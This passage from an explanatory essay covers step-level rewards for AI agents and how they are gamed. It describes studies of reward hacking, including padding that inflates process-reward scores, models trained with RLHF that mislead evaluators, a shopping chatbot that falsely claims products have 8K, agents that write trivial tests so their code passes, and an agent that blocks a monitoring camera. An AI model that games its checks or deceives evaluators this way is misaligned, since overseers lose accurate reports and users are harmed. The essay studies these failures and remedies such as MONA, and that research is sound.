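This reverses the formula that explained the drawer experiment. In that experiment, training made high-scoring behavior more frequent, so a rise in frequency should indicate a high score. With β = 1, an action whose probability rose from 10% to 30% gets a score of 1.10, and one whose probability fell from 10% to 2% gets −1.61. Oh and colleagues call this score the progress advantage. They prove that it equals the advantage exactly if training has reached the best policy for its reward, including the penalty for departing from the reference.

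Across four sets of agent tasks, an average attempt succeeded 33.1% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter model and 54.7% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Using the score to choose one of eight attempts on each task raised average success to 38.8% and 62.1%. Choosing with the best separately trained reward model gave 33.6% and 54.9%, and a perfect selector would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%.

The scores also helped predict which attempts had failed. For three of the four agents on airline customer service, the progress advantage was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On retail customer service, the judge was clearly better for three of the four.

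Developers rarely publish the exact reference model, so Oh and colleagues usually had to use a substitute. They also chose the best way to combine the scores for each application, although using a single method across applications still beat the alternatives. They tested the progress advantage as a way to select and monitor finished attempts, but not as a reward for further training.

### What step scores inherit from the outcome check

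Many step scores look like process supervision but depend on an outcome check. If the check is faulty, its errors carry over to the scores for individual steps.

In the earlier example, the migration test counts tables but not customers. A script that stops at every malformed record might raise the chance of passing from 60% to 70%, because the agent still has many problems to fix. A script that silently skips those records might raise it to 95%. The careful step therefore earns 0.10 for progress, while the careless one earns 0.35. These step scores teach the agent exactly which step to do carelessly, probably faster than the final test alone would.

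The labels for AgentPRM and *Rewarding Progress* come from outcomes in this way. The progress advantage has a similar weakness because it measures what earlier training made more likely. If that training rewarded false reports of completed work, false reports will score well.

A learned step scorer can also introduce errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the opportunities for gaming that developers removed when they replaced learned outcome scores with programmatic checks. It proposes using programmatic checks for steps too, testing each one against a declared specification of its inputs and outputs. Such a check can confirm that a migration script returns a list of customers, but a list with customers missing might still pass.

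Human labels don't depend on an outcome check, but they include the labelers' mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from a third source, the proof checker Lean, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. This suits mathematics better than most agent tasks, which have no complete formal specification.

Evaluation may not reveal these errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, warns that the step scores used in training and those used in evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent can then do well on both while making the same mistake.

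### What happens when models optimize step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a test that Lightman and colleagues had left out, training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics problems with only a process reward model's scores as reward. The scores rose above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute about 43% of the rise in reward to changes in style.

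The two reward models in the study led to different behavior. With Skywork's, the trained model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With Qwen's, it avoided mistakes by writing very short solutions with little substance. The researchers used Qwen's lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so adding a step could lower the reward but never raise it.

The setup made failure likely because the problems were very hard for such a small model and no reward depended on the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can earn high step scores while solving almost none of the problems. It doesn't show how often this would happen with a more capable model or an additional outcome reward.

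Tests without any training revealed some of the weaknesses. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, Skywork's model usually lowered its score sharply, while Qwen's often left it unchanged. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's model penalized some solutions heavily but still gave others high scores. Rewording a solution without changing its meaning had little effect on either model, so a developer who ran only that test would have judged both reliable.

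*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions by changing the solutions' structure without changing whether they were correct. Adding redundant steps raised the score of Qwen's model by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. Math-Shepherd, a model trained on labels derived from final answers, was the most sensitive to the order of the steps. Reordering them where the logic allowed reduced the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23, and raised its score by more than a tenth in 32.8% of cases.

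The effect of extra steps depends partly on how engineers combine the scores. In this example, a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and someone adds four restatements that score 0.95 each:

| Score for the whole solution | Original | With restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the steps | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Lowest step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product of the steps | 0.22 | 0.18 |

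Averaging the step scores rewards padding and makes a faulty step matter less. Using the lowest score or the product avoids this, but can reward a model for doing less. For a coding agent, the choice could affect whether it runs pointless checks or skips necessary ones.

One remedy is to train the reward model on mistakes that are harder to detect. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained one model to turn correct steps into convincing errors and another to detect them. Solvers guided by the resulting reward model were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest existing process reward model, and 5.3 points more accurate on unfamiliar types of problem. The system checked whether a changed step was really wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. A team training an agent on open-ended work would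 need some other way to tell a convincing error from an unusual but correct step.

### Combining the two rewards

Adding step scores doesn't always help, even in mathematics. In an early test, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan et al., 2023) found that training on a process reward model's scores improved accuracy on grade-school problems but reduced it on the harder MATH problems. Setlur and colleagues note that automated process reward models before theirs had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%. They got larger gains by rewarding each step for how much it changed the chance of success, while keeping the outcome reward.

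Step scores are most clearly useful when every attempt gets the same outcome. A common training method compares several attempts at one task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If eight attempts at the migration all fail the final test, they all receive zero and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one converted 40 tables correctly and another converted none. The agent also learns nothing if all eight succeed, although some may have taken unnecessary risks.

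Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, address this by checking specific pieces of an agent's work with fixed rules. For example, their system checks whether quoted evidence appears in the source, whether an equation is correct, and whether the agent's own tests pass when run again. The total reward for an attempt is

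$$R = wE + (1 - w)P$$

where E is the outcome reward, P is the combined score from the checks, and w sets the balance between them. All three lie between 0 and 1. The first 50 training updates use only the outcome reward. After that, the system draws a random w for each group of attempts at the same task.

On questions that require combining information from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 60.2% correctly, compared with 57.7% with outcome rewards alone. The gain is modest, but the checks need no human labels and are probably harder to fool than a learned score. Xu and colleagues stress that passing a check establishes only the property it tests. For example, an answer can be wrong even if every quotation in it is accurate.

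When the two rewards conflict, the weight w on the outcome reward determines which attempt receives more. An attempt with the right answer that passes none of the step checks receives w, while one with a wrong answer that passes all of them receives 1 − w. The wrong answer therefore receives more whenever w is below 0.5, which happens in about half of the groups when weights are random. Keeping w above 0.5 would prevent this, but it would also let a faulty outcome check outweigh sound steps.

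## How well can people judge unfinished work and foresee its outcome?

Step ratings deserve more weight the more often raters are right. Someone rating a half-finished database migration has to check the work so far and predict its outcome. Checking is easier to study, because researchers can compare people's verdicts with known answers.

### Checking finished work under time pressure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate the output of small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

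In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

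The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model built for that task and with a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The last column covers cases where the model was wrong both before and after training:

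| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators with a 58.5% error rate did worse than chance, which would be 50% with two possible answers. They hadn't stopped trying, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before.

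Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Training made its arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) describes serious flaws in the training. The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it couldn't reward correct answers except by chance. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but do little to make the answers more accurate.

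Chandna and his coauthors reran the training with the general reward model, full passages, and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

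Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the prompts. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often normal training produces misleading models, but it is better evidence about how well the evaluators caught errors. Even before the disputed training, they approved more than 40% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs, on tasks much smaller than a database migration.

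### Judging the pace of familiar work

Experts who know their material and have plenty of time might do better. METR tested this with 16 experienced software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

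For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results correspond to these times with AI allowed:

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured figure is 102 to 139 minutes, so even the low end shows no time saved. The measured times came from the developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so their mistake was probably about how long the work would have taken without AI. None of them did the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison.

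The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 developers, starting in August 2025. Those who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers declined to take part and 30 to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

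People's estimates of their own gains are still hard to trust. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to finish tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project hardly needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also reviewed the public work of two people who had reported gains of at least tenfold and concluded that both had overstated them.

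These findings apply only partly to agent ratings. The developers were judging a tool's average effect on their own work, whereas an evaluator judges the state of a task that an agent is doing. The developers had to imagine how their work would have gone without the tool, which someone choosing the better of two clips doesn't have to do. The first study was also small, and the developers weren't rating an agent that had trained on their ratings.

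However, someone who rates a migration as 60% complete also has to estimate how much work remains, which they can't observe and which includes problems nobody has found yet. The outside experts, who did none of the work, were even further off than the developers, so how the work felt can't be the only cause of the error. The errors also leaned in one direction on average. Such a bias doesn't cancel out over many ratings, as random errors tend to, and training can exploit it.

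### Choosing between research plans

People choosing between plans have no finished work to check, so they must rely on foresight. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Random preferences would agree about half the time, and the initial preferences agreed 53% of the time. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers reported strong confidence after the discussion, others agreed with them 68% of the time. Among those confident preferences, agreement was 83% when the two scores were at least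 two points apart, although fewer than 20 comparisons met that condition.

The final TASTE test consists of 92 pairs of proposals with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. The team estimates that experienced researchers agree with the test's labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two proposals' scores could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

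The 77% therefore describes unusually clear cases. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. When two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they agree in a share a of cases, their average accuracy must lie between

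$$\frac{1-a}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+a}{2}$$

With 77% agreement, the researchers' average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. With the initial 53%, it could be no higher than 76.5%. Low agreement limits how good their foresight can be, but high agreement doesn't show that it is good, because researchers who share a mistaken belief about which methods work will agree on wrong predictions.

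Baig and colleagues also analyzed why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual scoring and four for discussion. More time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings, but more reading wouldn't settle how well an untested technique works.

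Replacing the researchers with a language model would make the ratings worse. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Models tended to favor proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In the examples so far, people made poor predictions even though no one was trying to influence them. Training an AI system on those predictions gives it an incentive to influence them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in systems that give advice.

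Suppose a customer who needs an 8K television asks a shop's chatbot for help. Let s be the facts about the televisions and z the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect if the facts are s and they decide what to buy based on z.

The foresight value is the benefit that the customer expects, averaged over the customer's own beliefs b about the facts:

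$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

The hindsight value uses the same customer and the same decision, but takes the facts from a separate model of the world, W:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

The conversation can change the beliefs b but must not change the probabilities P^W. Foresight feedback is a rating given before the outcome is known, and hindsight feedback is one given after the evaluator has seen a real or simulated outcome.

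For example, let a suitable television be worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The product description doesn't mention the resolution, and similar televisions have 8K 30% of the time:

| What the chatbot tells the customer | Customer's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description doesn't say, but 8K is unlikely | 30% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
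| The television has 8K | 95% | Buys it | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The false claim raises the foresight value because it changes what the customer expects, even though the television is the same. A customer who rates the chatbot right after the conversation therefore rewards it for the claim.

The same can happen with progress ratings. A coding agent migrating a website might describe a risky shortcut as "fully compatible with the old website". An evaluator who believes this will expect the migration to turn out better and will rate its progress higher.

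### Satisfied customers with the wrong product

Liang and his coauthors tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer needed a particular feature and chose between three products with eight features each. The chatbot had the full product details, while the customer had to ask for them. A larger language model played the customers and provided the training feedback by comparing the chatbot's conversations.

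The researchers measured the real benefit to customers with a score called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

They trained the chatbot with feedback given either right after the conversation or after the simulated customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. They also compared two training methods, one that learns a reward model and one that adjusts the chatbot directly to the comparisons:

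| Training method | Timing of feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot's customers became more satisfied during training while their true utility fell below zero, so they would have done better buying nothing. True utility averaged −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought an unsuitable product. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. This chatbot claimed that two did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly told the customer that none did.

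The chatbots trained with hindsight had much lower satisfaction ratings, so a company that looked only at ratings would have chosen the chatbots that harmed its customers.

The researchers then had 200 people use one of two chatbots, based on a different language model and trained with the direct method. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price before deciding whether to buy an imaginary product. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it, and participants rated the chatbot again:

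| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, although one had helped people and the other had harmed them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

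The study shows that people can be satisfied with advice that harms them, though it used only ten shopping scenarios. The participants' ratings did not train either chatbot, so the study doesn't show that training on real people's immediate ratings would have produced such a harmful chatbot.

### How a simulated outcome changes the incentive

In the television example, a false claim still persuades the customer to buy. The simulation then determines whether the television has 8K, and in 70% of cases the evaluator learns that it doesn't. The average reward for the false claim falls from 0.90 to −0.40, which is below the reward of 0 for an honest answer. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it no longer earns reward for raising the customer's expectations.

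The simulation doesn't need to be perfect. If it gave the television a 45% chance of having 8K instead of 30%, the reward for the false claim would still be negative, at −0.10. At 60% the reward would be 0.20, so the chatbot would again learn to make the claim. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small language model to simulate outcomes, true utility with the reward-model method was 0.12, lower than the 0.18 with the larger simulator but far better than the −0.71 with immediate feedback.

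The method assumes that the simulated facts don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. When a language model is the simulator, the researchers propose keeping the conversation out of its instructions. Otherwise it might treat the false claim as evidence and generate a customer happily watching 8K films, which would bring back the original incentive.

This separation is straightforward in a shop, where the product details exist apart from the conversation, but harder for a coding agent. To predict the outcome of a migration, a simulator needs the agent's scripts, which may contain comments such as "handles all accented names correctly". Engineers could remove the comments, or run the scripts on a copy of the database and compare the records.

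Independence also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly assumes that every television of a certain brand has 8K, the chatbot can earn reward by recommending that brand. Robometer has the same problem when it gives high scores for opening the wrong drawer. Another objection is that approval based on outcomes gives an agent a reason to plan ahead to influence those outcomes, which brings back reward hacking over many steps.

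### When hindsight isn't available

Some outcomes take too long. Liang and his coauthors prove that if evaluators watch only N steps after the interaction, the estimated difference in value between two policies is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\left(r_{\max} - r_{\min}\right)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If these are 1 and 0 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and the error is at most 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. If γ is 0.999, so that the distant future counts for more, the highest total is 1,000 and the error after 500 steps can be as large as 606. The guarantee is weak when much of a decision's value comes long after the evaluators stop watching.

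Judging the proposals in TASTE by their actual results would be slow and expensive. Baig and colleagues based them on human-written projects designed to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. If the new proposals need as much, carrying out all 50 in the test would take 200 months of project time and up to $3 million in computing. A simulation would be cheaper, but it would have to predict how well new techniques work, which is what the researchers disagreed about.

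Other outcomes can't be undone. If an agent deletes the only backup of a database, hindsight feedback can train the next version of the agent but can't recover the data. Liang and his coauthors simulated outcomes partly to avoid exposing people to real harm. Engineers can test a migration on a copy of the database, though the copy may not show what happens when customers place orders during the migration.

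Evaluators may also be unable to interpret an outcome they can see. In Wen et al.'s study, students could run the programs they judged and see the results, yet they approved 48% of the wrong ones after the model had been trained. In the shopping study, the researchers told buyers whether the product met their requirement, but after a real migration, the shop's owner sees only part of the outcome and may have nobody to point out missing customers.

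## Does approving one step at a time prevent longer deceptions?

Feedback on outcomes exposes false promises, but it can also reward an agent for arranging an outcome that looks good. Suppose the coding agent has to write a script that checks the new database, and then carry out the migration. A script that ignores customers with accented names is easier to pass. If the agent then loses those customers' records, the database still passes, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives credit to every step, including writing the weak check.

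Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. They define it as a case where an agent earns a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own. Here, the agent gains nothing extra from the weak check until the migration passes it, and the careless migration would have failed a proper check. An evaluator who looks at either step alone may see nothing wrong.

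Developers usually fix reward hacking by noticing the trick and changing the reward. Farquhar and his coauthors, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted a method that would work even if nobody noticed the trick.

### Forecasts in place of later rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s_i learns to choose the action a_i that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

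The first term is the reward for the action itself, and the second is the expected total of later rewards, discounted by γ. Because of the second term, passing the check at step 40 can reinforce choosing a weak check at step 3.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the second term. The agent learns to maximize

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the evaluator's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training never credits the action with later rewards. The agent can still learn actions that help only much later, but only if the evaluator could see in advance why they would. Treating people's praise as an advantage, which already accounts for later rewards, leads to a similar rule.

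Rewarding individual steps doesn't by itself prevent longer deceptions. If the algorithm still adds up rewards along the trajectory, it favors steps that look good to the evaluator and also set up a high-scoring result. The discussion in *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, separates two conditions: the feedback must concern the step rather than its real outcome, and the algorithm must not carry rewards backwards in time. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, confirmed there that this was the same idea Steven Byrnes had examined in 2023. The paper added a formal statement and experiments.

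The formal statement is a theorem about incentives, based on a diagram in which arrows run from each action to the state it affects, from that state to the next, and from every state to its reward. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary training, later rewards also count, so such paths run through every later state. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the agent has no incentive to control anything beyond that step.

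The agent does have an incentive to control the approval, because it gets the reward if it can make a bad action look useful. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and a trained agent may behave in ways that training never rewarded.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a one-step agent can perform well if the forecasts behind the approval are good. If the approval equals the return that an expert could expect after the action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert by the task's reward. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. An ideal potential lets an agent look only one step ahead for the same reason.

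### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment resembles the migration check. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers kept a separate set of good tests to measure real quality.

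The test-writing reward counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total reward is 1.1 with trivial tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 in both cases.

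After about 500 updates, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Later in training, the model with ordinary training switched to programs that returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models scored lower than the ordinarily trained models on the tests they wrote themselves, but higher on the separate tests.

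Both methods used the same ratings, so better supervision can't explain the difference. MONA also didn't reward the model for covering the problem well. The model presumably kept writing varied tests because it already did so before training, and training didn't reward it for stopping. A model that started out writing weak tests might have kept writing them.

In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from the summary. Hidden information that the model was not supposed to use influenced the decision under ordinary training but not under MONA.

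These experiments had only two steps each, and the researchers designed them to make reward hacking easy to observe. They told the programming model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because without this instruction it was already too good at the problems to improve. In a third language-model experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents tried this and then went back to competing. Since ordinary training produced no lasting hack, the auctions couldn't show whether MONA prevents one.

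### Why blocking the camera pays

Longer strategies were easier to study in a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves on a grid, usually four squares by four, that contains two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera points along the bottom row toward the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole. But if the agent blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other into the hole undetected, then push in the first and earn the reward for both.

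Suppose the direct route takes 5 moves. With the camera blocked, the first box goes in at move 9 and the second at move 15. The agent's optimization horizon, the number of future moves whose rewards count, determines which route is better:

| Optimization horizon | Direct route | Blocking the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 10 moves | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 15 moves | 0.95 | 1.85 |

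With a horizon of 4, the agent has no reason to approach the hole. At 10, the direct route is slightly better because it takes less time. At 15, the second box comes into range and blocking is worth almost twice as much.

MONA uses a horizon of one move and adds approval to make up for the short horizon. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that always delivers one box and stops. A move that leaves the agent 4 moves from finishing properly gets an approval of 0.96, while a move toward blocking the camera, which might leave it 7 moves away, gets 0.93. The agent therefore takes the direct route, even though nobody has told the evaluator that blocking the camera is possible.

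Under the same rule, an agent that started with the camera blocked and one box already in the hole would push in the second box, because that move immediately earns a reward of 1. MONA removes the incentive to reach that position but does not correct the bad reward there.

The experiments matched this account. A fully short-sighted agent with accurate approval delivered one box, and agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. On average over ten runs, ordinary PPO ended up blocking the camera, while MONA did the intended task. When they started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned that behavior. MONA can therefore remove a hack an agent has already learned as well as keep it from discovering one, which matters for language models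 that may already know many hacks.

### How accurate the forecasts need to be

The evaluator in Camera Dropbox had a perfect forecast, which nobody will have for a real migration. The researchers therefore added random errors to the approval. A wasted move lowers the total reward by only about 0.02, because the agent has to move away and then back, so even small errors can mislead an agent that plans one move ahead. An agent with a longer horizon also takes into account the reward of 1 for delivering a box, which is harder for the errors to obscure.

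Even with large errors, the agent performed well and never blocked the camera at some horizon. This is encouraging, since people's forecasts are often poor. But the researchers could find that horizon because they knew what the hack looked like and could count how often it happened. When they changed the world so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. Engineers who don't know which hacks are possible can't work out how long the shortest one takes.

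Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones. The developers who thought AI had made them faster were mostly wrong in the same direction. Similarly, an evaluator who consistently prefers tidy-looking code would reward it at every step.

Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

### Six ways to build an approval

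The theorem assumes that the approval doesn't depend on what the agent's action really leads to. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce one, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the evaluator judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves from there | The agent learns no plan that the evaluator couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent learns no plan whose value the evaluator can't see |
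| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high score without revealing that it would come from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can steer the evaluator into completing a hack without realizing it |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can exploit anything the simulator reproduces |
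| Lets the agent finish the real task and passes the final reward back | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have come up with. For example, an engineer might approve an unfamiliar way of copying a database after the agent explains it. The two language-model experiments used this kind of approval.

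Another experiment on the loan task tested a way of calculating approval that depends on outcomes. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval. This removed the trained model's incentive to coordinate with its own later self, but not its incentive to coordinate with the frozen model. Hidden information still influenced the decisions, because a summary got more approval if it led the frozen model to a high-scoring decision. The one-step horizon did not prevent this because the approval for a summary already included the result of a decision based on it.

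This result bears on many current step scores, including those of Setlur and colleagues and of Xi and colleagues. These scores come from outcomes, so training on them one step at a time would not be MONA. Mainstream research is moving further toward scores based on outcomes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, for example, introduces a method that uses the final outcome to refine the value of each earlier step.

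Farquhar and colleagues tested only a few points on this range, so their ordering of the six methods rests mostly on argument. They left others to measure how much safety each method gives up and how much performance it gains.

### Foresight or hindsight

The shopping chatbot example seems to support the opposite advice, since hindsight feedback stopped rewarding the chatbots for false claims. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help with this single-step failure, but object that it encourages failures that take several steps.

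An evaluator who waits until the website breaks won't believe the agent's claim that a migration shortcut was compatible with it, so hindsight is better in this case. But if the agent writes the weak checking script and later passes it, an evaluator who waits sees a successful check and approves of everything that led to it. An evaluator who rated the script before the migration might also have missed its weakness, but MONA wouldn't have rewarded the agent for making it weak.

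The choice therefore depends on how much the agent can influence the evidence about the outcome. If another team holds a list of all the customers and the agent can't touch it, hindsight feedback based on comparing that list with the new database would be hard to manipulate. If the evidence is a test, log or report that the agent produced, waiting for it may teach the agent to produce better-looking evidence. For future systems much more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues recommend rating steps in advance and using other methods, such as AI help for raters, against single-step deception. Their experiments show the danger of outcome-based approval, but they did not compare this combination with hindsight feedback.

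A small amount of hindsight may be harmless. In the discussion of the blog post, Shah recommended showing the supervisor of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. That would prevent many simple mistakes without revealing the outcome of a long plan.

### Replacing the perfect evaluator with a learned one

MONA is practical only if someone can provide the approval it requires. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the perfect forecasts with learned ones. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves, one to predict the probability that an attempt would end in the intended behavior and the other the probability that it would end in hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

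| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers published. Heath checked the figures but did not repeat those full training runs. The third row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, while the original runs took about a million. None of his runs with learned approval exceeded 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run.

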